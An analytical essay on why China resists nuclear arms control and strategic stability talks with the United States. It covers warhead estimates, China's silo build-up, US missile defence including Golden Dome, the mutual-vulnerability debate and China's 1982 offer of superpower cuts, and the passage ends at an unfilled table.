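# Why China resists strategic stability and arms control talks with the United States

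## Background: the arsenals, the vocabulary and the record of talks

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. It has never signed an agreement with the United States that limits how many nuclear weapons it may hold, and it has often declined or broken off talks with much more modest aims. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits in 1969 and signed their first agreements in 1972. Treaties or informal restraint then limited the two largest arsenals for most of the next half-century, until the last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

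Hostility alone cannot explain China's resistance to talks, because hostile states have reached arms control agreements before. McKeon and Melamed, in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1972 agreements during the Vietnam War. They concluded a later treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, while Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan.

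Several proposed explanations for resisting talks are specific to China. The United States has not said plainly that it accepts China's ability to retaliate. China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and secrecy helps protect it. Many in Beijing suspect that arms control is a way to hold China back, and Chinese officials expect political relations to improve before talks, especially over Taiwan. Weighing these explanations requires agreed definitions and some figures on the arsenals.

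### The vocabulary

Americans usually use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Chinese officials often use the phrase more broadly, to include the political relationship between the powers. In 2016, an advisory board to the US State Department divided the idea into two parts. *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, Saalman's paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes the board's definitions.

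Crisis stability means that neither side believes it would benefit from starting a war in a crisis. A government that keeps all its missiles in known silos undermines crisis stability, because it may feel that it must fire them early or lose them. Arms race stability means that neither side has reason to think building more or different weapons would change the situation. It is lost if one country fields enough interceptors to stop fifty missiles, because its rival then has a reason to build fifty more.

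Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategists speak of mutual vulnerability when two countries each have this capability whatever the other does first. A second strike does not require a large force or one that is always ready to fire. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that no attacker could be sure of preventing Chinese retaliation, because China can disperse its mobile launchers among tunnels across vast mountain areas. Their judgement covers whether some missiles would survive but leaves open how many of those would get past American missile defences, which is what troubles Chinese planners.

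Since 1964, China has declared that it will never use nuclear weapons unless an enemy attacks it with them, a policy known as no first use. The United States has never adopted such a policy. The pledge is hard to assess from outside because it concerns what a government would do in an extreme crisis. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit China's nuclear forces. They also quote the Pentagon's view that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Still, they find little evidence that the Chinese government has moved away from the policy.

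Five other terms are easily confused in news reports. Disarmament means eliminating weapons, eventually all of them. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way to check compliance, on the premise that both sides will keep arsenals. Risk reduction covers measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, which make accidental or mistaken war less likely without limiting weapons or their use. Talks can be a dialogue, which is a non-binding exchange of views, or a negotiation, which aims at agreed commitments.

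A government can favour one of these and refuse another. China has called for complete nuclear disarmament since the 1960s and has refused arms control with the United States throughout. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and said that their governments would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They promised to exchange views about risk reduction and proliferation, but their statement set out no steps towards limits on anybody's weapons.

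### The three stockpiles

The most widely used public estimates come from SIPRI's yearbook. In the 2026 edition Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these figures for January 2026:

| | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
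| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none |

The military stockpile is the figure to compare because it includes every warhead a country could use after some preparation. China's is about a sixth the size of the American stockpile and a seventh the size of the Russian one. The gap is far wider in deployed warheads, those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, because China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is a guess based partly on private remarks by American officials.

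The estimate of 620 warheads is less well corroborated than its wide use suggests. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda produced both the SIPRI estimate and, with two colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, the one that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in July 2026. The other main count is the Pentagon's, whose December 2025 annual report to Congress said that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). The two counts agree, but they are not independent. Kristensen and colleagues write that they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to new silos, and they have seen no widespread loading of those silos in commercial satellite images. Perhaps a quarter of the estimated stockpile therefore consists of warheads that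 China is inferred to have made but has not visibly fielded.

The arsenal's growth is much less doubtful than its exact size. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) puts the 2019 figure at about 290 warheads, so the arsenal has more than doubled in seven years. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching that number from 620 in January 2026 would take about 75 to 95 new warheads a year, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. The average since 2019 has been under 50, and SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025, though single-year changes in such rough estimates do not mean much. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon appears simply to have extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. They call the result potentially feasible, and note that the Pentagon's reports since 2023 have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads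 by 2035.

American forecasts of China's warhead count have often been wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count for that year was in the low 200s. When the first Trump administration said the arsenal would at least double within a decade, McKeon and Melamed reported that outside analysts were doubtful and noted that official predictions had consistently been too high. By the Pentagon's count, the arsenal doubled in about two years, much faster than the administration had forecast.

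It is unclear whether China's supply of fissile material will slow its nuclear buildup. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. They estimate that this could support roughly 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, and that a much larger arsenal would require new production. Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than analysts often assume. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

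### What China has built since 2020

China's new missile silos attracted the most attention. Since March 2020 China has been building three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Yulin. They are for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can fire at short notice because they don't have to fuel them first. China is also adding 30 silos in mountainous areas further east for an older liquid-fuel missile. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American force.

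Outsiders disagree about how many of China's silos contain missiles. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100. SIPRI's press release puts the number in the hundreds, although the yearbook chapter it is based on repeats the Pentagon's lower figure. Some silos may not have worked for a time. American intelligence reports in early 2024 described lids that would not open properly because of corruption in the missile force and its suppliers. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, which Kristensen and colleagues interpret as a sign of repairs.

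China has also expanded its mobile forces. It now has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, up from 18 in 2018. This missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam, and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Most of the DF-26 force probably has a conventional role, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the whole force has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads.

China has six nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines and has been refitting them with the JL-3, a missile with a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres. The JL-3 could reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters, but it could not reach the American mainland from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base. The submarines are noisy by American and Russian standards, and their quieter successor is behind schedule.

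The bomber force is the weakest part of China's nuclear arsenal. China gave its air force a nuclear mission again in about 2018 and paraded an air-launched ballistic missile for that mission in September 2025. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously estimate that China has 20 suitable aircraft and up to 20 missiles. One brigade is publicly known to have the mission, and a long-range stealth bomber is still in development.

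Early warning may matter more for stability than any of these weapons. The Pentagon believes that China had five warning satellites by early 2025. Its latest report says that they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the detection. Together, the satellites and radars would allow launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors report an attack and before the warheads land. The United States and Russia have kept that option for decades. Launch on warning is compatible with no first use on paper, since the enemy has already fired, but a launch in response to a false alarm would be a first strike.

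Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence why China is expanding its nuclear forces. Some American officials see a drive for parity with the United States, or preparation to coerce China's neighbours. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, attributes the expansion to a change of adversary. In this account, China built its earlier force to threaten Soviet cities and had almost no means of retaliating against the United States. Its leaders decided the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, after they had come to regard the United States as the main threat. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity, and even the Pentagon's old figure of 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. The Chinese government's white paper of November 2025 says that China keeps its forces at "the minimum level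 required for national security" but does not define the minimum, and the government has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist.

### New START

New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, shows what full-scale arms control involves. It allowed each side 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers; 1,550 warheads on them; and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty left out warheads in storage and shorter-range nuclear weapons, so both countries could comply while keeping stockpiles of several thousand warheads. The two sides checked compliance intensively. Saalman reports that by early 2022 they had carried out 328 on-site inspections, sent each other more than 23,100 notifications and exchanged 42 sets of data on their forces. Inspections stopped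 during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Kristensen and Korda note that outside analysts thereby lost the official figures they had relied on for deployed American and Russian weapons.

China was never a party to New START, and no foreign inspector has ever counted warheads on a Chinese missile. President Trump hoped to bring Xi Jinping into a new agreement after the treaty expired, according to *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026).

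### Nuclear contacts between the United States and China

McKeon and Melamed write that China and the United States have "almost no tradition of bilateral dialogue or negotiation on strategic issues". The list below covers six decades but is short, and much of it consists of public declarations and of treaties or statements that other countries also joined. P5 stands for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

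| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1963 | China denounces the Partial Test Ban Treaty and proposes a world conference on abolishing nuclear weapons |
| October 1964 | China tests its first nuclear weapon and declares a policy of no first use |
| March 1992 | China joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| January 1994 | China proposes a no-first-use treaty to the rest of the P5 |
| September 1996 | China and the United States sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
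| June 1998 | Presidents Clinton and Jiang agree not to target nuclear weapons at each other's countries |
| 2004–2019 | American and Chinese experts and officials hold an unofficial dialogue on nuclear strategy |
| April 2008 | The two governments hold official talks on nuclear policy and strategy |
| September 2009 | The P5 hold their first conference on disarmament, in London |
| May 2011 | Civilian and military officials hold the first Strategic Security Dialogue |
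| July 2020 | China restates its refusal to join three-power arms control negotiations |
| November 2021 | Presidents Biden and Xi discuss strategic stability talks |
| January 2022 | The P5 affirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| November 2023 | American and Chinese officials hold arms control talks in Washington |
| July 2024 | China suspends the arms control talks |
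| September 2024 | China notifies the United States before an intercontinental missile test |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | American and Chinese officials meet quietly about alleged Chinese nuclear tests |
| 19 November 2026 | The United States, China and Russia announce a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation |

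## Mutual vulnerability: what China wants acknowledged first

One Chinese objection to nuclear talks with the United States comes straight out of American deterrence theory. It has four steps:

1. A nuclear relationship is stable only if each side could retaliate after the other struck first.
2. The United States has never plainly accepted that China could retaliate.
3. The United States is building missile defences and long-range conventional weapons that might take that ability away.
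4. Talks under these conditions would manage an inequality, with China on the weaker side of it.

Li Bin, a leading Chinese arms control expert at Tsinghua University, sets out most of this reasoning in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. Li argues that the United States has so many nuclear weapons that a first strike would destroy most of China's, and a small number of interceptors could then stop the few that survived. A missile defence too small to stop a full Chinese attack might therefore still stop Chinese retaliation, which is the only kind of nuclear attack China's no-first-use policy permits.

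American strategists use the term "damage limitation" for efforts to shrink an enemy's nuclear attack by destroying missiles on the ground, intercepting them in flight or disabling them some other way. Li counts American work on tracking Chinese submarines and watching mobile missile launchers from space as damage limitation. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traces a decade of Chinese assessments and finds concern about American conventional precision missiles, including the prospect of ground-launched ones in East Asia. If such missiles destroyed Chinese nuclear launchers, China would lose part of its deterrent before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

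Li writes that Chinese scholars see a contradiction in Washington asking to discuss strategic stability while building weapons that undermine it. One explanation is that the American experts who attend the dialogues favour stability but cannot bind the officials who decide what to build. According to Li, the government has also avoided the subject itself. American and Chinese specialists began meeting at an arms control conference in Monterey, California, in 1998. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration asked the organisers to drop strategic stability from the agenda and keep topics such as non-proliferation.

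In the newspaper opinion piece *US must adapt its nuclear arms control policies*, Khalid connects the complaint to China's reluctance to talk. In Khalid's view, Beijing believes Washington refuses to acknowledge shared vulnerability, and worries that Washington would use a dialogue to curb China's arsenal and make it easier to destroy.

### What American governments have said

The Pentagon openly told Congress in December 2025 that China's build-up was making the United States increasingly vulnerable, as Noury reported in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). Chinese experts also want the United States to say that it accepts this vulnerability and will not try to reverse it. Li describes an American debate between people who call China's ability to retaliate "a fact of life" and people who say that the United States cannot accept nuclear vulnerability.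 Successive US governments have avoided taking a side.

In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out its nuclear policy, the Obama administration proposed high-level talks with China on strategic stability. In a missile defence review the same year, it said that it did not intend its homeland interceptors to affect the strategic balance with China or Russia. But it did not state in either document that the United States accepted mutual vulnerability with China. Li does not regard such assurances as a substantial answer to Chinese criticism.

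The first Trump administration took a harder line in its 2018 posture review. According to Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, the roles that the review gave the American arsenal included deterring non-nuclear attacks and limiting damage if deterrence failed. The administration's 2019 missile defence review still relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, rather than interceptors, to deal with large Russian and Chinese missile forces. Hiim and Trøan report that Chinese observers nonetheless took the 2019 review as another sign that the United States wanted "absolute security". The Biden administration kept the same approach in 2022, with interceptors for North Korea and deterrence for Russia and China. For about fifteen years, then, American missile defence policy did not in practice try to block Chinese retaliation, but no administration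 promised that this would last.

It ended in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from peer adversaries as well as smaller states. Li quotes another Chinese scholar, Guo Xiaobing, as saying that the United States had never before publicly aimed its strategic missile defences at peers or near-peers. From a Chinese perspective, Li writes, the United States had publicly abandoned strategic stability.

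In April 2026 Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary responsible for space policy, rejected the theory behind the Chinese argument. Senator Angus King had asked him why deterrence would not work against China when it had worked for decades against the Soviet Union without a missile shield. Berkowitz answered that "strategic stability cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He added that Russia and China build missile defences of their own, and so do not accept for themselves the vulnerability they call stabilising for the United States.

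The charge of a double standard is partly fair, but it weakens the Chinese argument less than it seems to, because the two countries' defences face very different threats. China's would have to cope with an American force of about 1,800 promptly deliverable warheads (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026), while American defences would face whatever remained of a much smaller Chinese force after an American attack.

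Four months later Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and a more senior official, sounded quite different. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in Omaha that both countries had nuclear weapons and so "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Colby was leading a "nuclear strategy review", a less formal exercise than the posture reviews, and NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. That change would be a real concession to the Chinese view if it survived. But a senior congressional staff member told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with the president's stated position.

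Colby described a limit on what American forces can achieve, and Berkowitz refused to base policy on that limit. Their statements do not strictly contradict each other, and neither offers a commitment to a Chinese official looking for one.

Beijing is likely to dislike another part of the planned shift. Colby wants "rationally employable, limited options" for controlling escalation in regional wars (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). According to Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), mainstream Chinese analysts judge whether a nuclear strategy is aggressive by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. Dropping damage limitation would make the United States look less interested in winning a nuclear war, but adding options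 for using small nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan would make it look more willing to start one.

### The interceptors and Golden Dome

The current defence against intercontinental missiles is small. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* lists 44 Ground-Based Interceptors, the same number as nine years ago. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, the Bush administration planned for 44 and the Obama administration cut the plan to 30. The Pentagon restored the higher figure in 2013 and installed the last interceptor in November 2017. Berkowitz told the Senate that the system was designed for a small attack from North Korea and has very limited capability against any other country's ballistic missiles.

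Chinese planners may worry about more than those 44 interceptors. In 2020 the United States tested a regional defence interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, against an intercontinental target. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the interceptor was not developed for that purpose, and argues that plans to link regional defences with the homeland system threaten Chinese and Russian deterrents. If the linked system worked, the number of interceptors that could threaten China's deterrent would depend on how many of these smaller weapons the United States could put in the right places.

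Golden Dome is a much larger undertaking. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told the Senate that it would protect the whole country, that some of it would be working by the summer of 2028 and that it would cost about $183 billion into the 2030s. The non-partisan Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system with broadly the capabilities that Trump had ordered at $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Interceptors in orbit make up about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost, and Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein had conceded they might be too expensive to build. The Pentagon is still paying for work on them, and the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* mentions awards worth $3.2 billion in April 2026.

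Even the trillion-dollar version would not be a complete shield. CBO wrote that a full-scale attack by a peer or near-peer "could overwhelm" it, and that engaging every missile does not mean defeating every missile, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*. The finding helps Americans judge value for money, but it gives Chinese planners little comfort, because their concern is how the shield would perform against the missiles China had left after an American first strike. Berkowitz did not list a full-scale Chinese attack among the threats Golden Dome is for, but he said it would limit damage if deterrence broke down.

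### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows why the surviving force matters so much. Suppose ten Chinese warheads survive a first strike and head for the United States. The defenders fire four of their 44 interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of destroying it. A warhead gets through only if all four miss, which happens one time in sixteen, so on average 0.6 of the ten warheads arrive.

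Suppose 60 survive. The defenders can engage 44 of them once each, and 22 of those get through. The other 16 face no interceptors, so about 38 arrive. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the United States then builds more interceptors. CBO's notional system includes sites with 60 interceptors each, and one such site would bring the total to 104.

| Surviving warheads | Interceptors | Shots at each warhead | Average number arriving |
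|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 4 (with 4 interceptors unused) | 0.6 |
| 60 | 44 | 1 at 44 warheads, none at 16 | 38 |
| 60 | 104 | 2 at 44 warheads, 1 at 16 | 19 |
| 60 | 400 | 7 at 40 warheads, 6 at 20 | 0.6 |

If six times as many Chinese warheads survive a US first strike, about sixty times as many get through US missile defenses. This gives China a strong incentive to build more warheads, and it would take roughly 400 interceptors to offset that increase. But one extra interceptor site would halve the number that get through, so the United States also has a reason to build. China then has a reason to respond, which creates arms race instability.

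Even if an average of only 0.6 warheads gets through, the same assumptions imply about a 48 per cent chance that at least one of the ten does. An American president might well refuse to start a nuclear war at that risk. Li reports that Chinese researchers find their country's retaliatory capability to be limited, and says that only the United States can answer whether that is enough to deter it. China would then be relying on an American leader's caution, which gives Chinese planners an obvious reason to want a larger margin.

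The result for ten warheads depends heavily on the assumption that each shot is independent. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it may well fool the next three. If all four shots at a warhead succeed or fail together, an average of five warheads arrive instead of 0.6. The assumed 50 per cent success rate matters less. Puresource News cites a tally by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance of 12 hits in 21 tests between 1999 and 2023, or 57 per cent. At that rate, an average of 0.3 warheads out of ten would arrive, or 35 out of sixty. Tests may overstate the system's performance, since an enemy chooses when to attack and which decoys to use. But even if all 44 interceptors worked perfectly, sixteen of sixty warheads would get through.

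The number of surviving warheads matters most, and nobody knows it. If one in ten survived, China would need 600 warheads that could reach the United States to have sixty left. That is close to its entire stockpile, much of which is for shorter-range missiles. If China instead launched on warning, many more than sixty could be in flight.

### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

So far this section has used "strategic stability" in its narrow American sense. Li describes two Chinese schools of thought on the term. Technical and military experts, including Li himself, use it in the American sense. The other school, represented by the scholar Men Honghua, uses it to mean stability between nations as a whole, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li says this broader view is widely influential among international relations academics and foreign policy practitioners. This may be why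 nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often have general topics on the agenda.

Gallagher also found in 2019 that Chinese assessments of stability gave more weight to the overall political relationship than to details of the military balance. Many Chinese writers preferred the terms "strategic trust" or "strategic reassurance" because "strategic stability" sounded mechanical to them. Gallagher also sees a bargaining motive, because China can use its economic strength as leverage on security questions if talks about stability cover economics as well as weapons.

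Trump and Xi have since used "strategic stability" in its broad sense at their summits. In May 2026 they agreed to work towards "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to the Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi listed four features of that relationship at the White House in September: cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and promises of peace. The state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported that the two presidents added the next day that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". They used the phrase "strategic stability" again when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to Tan's *US and China agree to build 'constructive relationship of strategic stability'* (2026).

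Nothing in the Chinese texts supports the conclusion that Trump conceded mutual vulnerability, though an American arms control specialist who saw only the headlines might draw it. None of Xi's four features concerns weapons. Xinhua's commentary on the September meeting, *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026), discusses trade and artificial intelligence at some length but never mentions nuclear arms. Both governments can therefore endorse strategic stability without agreeing on anything about retaliation, and this ambiguity probably made the phrase easier to accept.

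Because there are two meanings, China may not be waiting for one particular acknowledgement. A statement about mutual vulnerability would meet the demand of Li's school, but diplomats who use the broader meaning could still call the relationship unstable because of tariffs or Taiwan.

### Why American officials and allies resist

The main American objection is that if neither side can use nuclear weapons without suffering a nuclear reply, the stronger side in a regional conflict may feel freer to fight with conventional forces. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, and Li names it as a reason Americans give for opposing mutual vulnerability. Geography gives some basis for the worry, because China would fight a war over Taiwan close to its own territory. Colby (2026) warned in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech from May, that an opponent in that position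 may care more about the outcome than Americans do.

Allies have a related fear that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend them. It has promised to defend dozens of countries, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and one speaker at a Cato Institute event recalled the question of how credible that promise is. A public statement that American cities will remain exposed to Chinese retaliation would invite Japan and South Korea to question the promise again. Khalid notes that American nuclear protection is one reason neither country has built its own weapons, and that if the protection ended, both could cite extraordinary events to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An acknowledgement would not end that protection, but it could strengthen politicians in Tokyo or Seoul who argue against relying on it.

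These objections have some merit, but they prove less than their proponents suggest. Senator King's question to Berkowitz points to the obvious reply, which is that deterrence held for decades without a shield while American cities were exposed to Soviet missiles. Berkowitz answered that the country now faces several nuclear-armed rivals with more sophisticated missiles. That supports better defences in general, but it does not show that acknowledging China's capability would make China bolder, since Chinese leaders already know what their missiles can do. The harm from an acknowledgement would come mostly from how allies and Congress reacted to it.

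American officials are also cautious because they do not take China's description of its strategy at face value. Zhao writes that American strategists expect any nuclear power losing a conventional war, including China, to threaten nuclear escalation. On that view, a promise to leave China's retaliatory force alone would also protect a force that China might use for coercion. Zhao thinks each side misreads the other and treats its own actions as merely a response.

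### Would an acknowledgement change what China does?

There is some reason to think that a US statement acknowledging mutual vulnerability would matter to China. Gallagher argues that Chinese officials attach much more importance to declarations of intent than American officials do, and that arms control has advanced when Chinese leaders believed the other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas. Li writes that the two countries could have an "asymmetric strategic stability", in which China keeps the smaller force, if the United States accepted China's retaliatory capability as a fact and gave up damage limitation against it. A statement would meet only the first of these conditions. If a president acknowledged mutual vulnerability while paying for Golden Dome, Chinese scholars would have another example of the contradiction they already complain about.

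The record of the past fifteen years is not encouraging either. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders settled on the scale of their new force in 2015 and 2016, while Obama was still in office and five years after his administration had offered its reassurances. The reassurances did not hold back the build-up, but they also fell short of a full acknowledgement, so this isn't a clean test. In August 2019, Gallagher attributed China's restraint partly to Chinese experts' confidence that the United States could not prevent China from retaliating. Work on the silo fields began seven months later. Either the experts had lost that confidence, or their views were a poor guide to what the leadership had already decided.

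Some Americans think vulnerability has little to do with the build-up. A reading list from CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, summarises a paper by Kyle Balzer and Dan Blumenthal of the American Enterprise Institute. They argue that the Communist Party wants to dominate the western Pacific and that China's nuclear expansion serves this aim. If they are right, Beijing would accept an American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability and keep building. We cannot tell from the arsenal alone whether they are right, because a country that wanted to be sure it could retaliate against an opponent with a growing missile shield would also build mobile missiles and silos and keep adding warheads.

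China's demand that the United States acknowledge mutual vulnerability is not absolute, since China agreed to the Shenzhen dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026 while the United States was going ahead with Golden Dome. Mutual vulnerability therefore looks like a weak explanation for China's refusal to talk, though a better one for its refusal to accept limits.

A larger arsenal weakens it further as a reason to avoid dialogue. In the calculation above, today's interceptors make little difference once sixty warheads survive. The Arms Control Association expects that, as China's arsenal grows, American strategic forces will soon be too few to meet the traditional requirements of damage limitation, and Colby seemed to admit this in his Omaha remark. Li regards the growth as stabilising for the same reason. If China can guarantee retaliation, it has less need for the United States to acknowledge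 mutual vulnerability.

Limits, however, would be risky for China if they covered only nuclear weapons. Suppose China agreed to stop at a force from which sixty warheads would survive, while the United States remained free to build interceptors. About 19 of those warheads would get through 104 interceptors, and fewer than one would get through 400. The United States could then decide how much of China's deterrent was left, and China would have given up the right to respond by building more warheads. For this reason, Hiim and Trøan consider an agreement on nuclear weapons alone almost impossible, and suggest that compromise on missile defence may also be needed. Khalid describes a proposal by the political scientist Fiona Cunningham to count missile defences, precision missiles and other non-nuclear weapons in the same strategic balance. Khalid thinks this would itself amount to recognising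 mutual vulnerability.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1972 and agreed to limit missiles and interceptors at the same time. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited interceptors, in 2002. A similar treaty with China would require Washington to accept a ceiling on Golden Dome, and nothing in Berkowitz's testimony suggests that Washington would consider one.

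## Unequal arsenals: the argument that the largest powers must cut first

Chinese officials who turn down an invitation to nuclear talks seldom start with interceptors. They start with the size of the arsenals. As premises and a conclusion, the official argument runs like this:

1. The United States and Russia hold the great majority of the world's nuclear warheads.
2. A country's responsibility for disarmament grows with the size of its arsenal.
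3. A treaty signed today would either fix China's inferiority or permit China to build up.
4. So the two largest powers must cut first, and China can join later.

The current version of this argument is in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. Rust (2025) points out in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* that it is China's first on the subject since 2005. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* adds that China had made no other statement of nuclear policy since its rapid build-up became public.

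In the white paper, China's government assigns "special and primary responsibilities" to the countries with the largest arsenals. It wants them to make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says all the nuclear-weapon states should then join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government does not say how deep the cuts must go or what would make conditions ripe.

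In the white paper, the Chinese government asks for a "downward balance" and undiminished security for all, but mostly leaves implicit the claim that a treaty would lock in China's inferiority. A Chinese foreign minister came closer to stating this claim outright in a 1982 speech, which also contained the most precise offer China has ever made.

### The test ban and the offer of 1982

China complained about unequal treatment before it had nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left themselves free to test underground. China was about fifteen months from its first test, which it would carry out above ground, on a tower. On 31 July its government denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected a nuclear monopoly, and called for a world conference to agree on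 destroying every nuclear weapon.

China's objection to the 1963 test ban treaty had some merit. American officials sounded out Moscow that summer about stopping China's nuclear programme, and the treaty did little to slow testing by its signatories. Charles Haughey, the Irish prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in 1982 that there had been some 800 tests since the treaty, compared with only 500 before it (United Nations, 1982). But the treaty would also have barred China from the only kind of test it was ready to conduct. China's principles and interests have coincided since 1963, so it is hard to tell how much the principles affect its position.

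In 1963 China wanted all countries to disarm together, but by 1982 it wanted the superpowers to go first. On 11 June that year its foreign minister, Huang Hua, proposed to the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union and the United States stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and cut all types of their nuclear weapons and delivery vehicles by 50 per cent. After that, China would join "all other nuclear States" in halting development and production and in reducing their arsenals.

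*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment book, describes China's offer as a promise to do "the same" as the superpowers. But according to the UN record, Huang said only that the other nuclear states should reduce their arsenals "according to an agreed scale and procedure", which left the size of China's cut to a later negotiation. The wording also seems to have required Britain and France to take part.

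China probably did not expect anyone to take up the offer. American and Soviet negotiators were due to open new talks on strategic weapons at the end of that month, after a decade in which both arsenals had grown. The CIA memorandum *China at the UN*, written before the session, described the Chinese as highly sceptical of disarmament negotiations and predicted that they would use the occasion to win favour in the Third World. Even so, China took a risk by naming a figure, because somebody might eventually meet it.

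Huang also explained Chinese diplomats' view of freeze proposals by arguing that whoever leads an arms race wants to freeze it, while whoever is behind wants to catch up. Huang was referring to the two superpowers, but the remark describes China's situation today rather well. It is also awkward for the government's claim in the white paper that China never has engaged and never will engage in a nuclear arms race, since Huang assumed that a country in second place would try to close the gap.

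### What became of the 50 per cent

China has stated its condition in several forms since then:

| Date | What the largest powers must do first | What China would then do |
|---|---|---|
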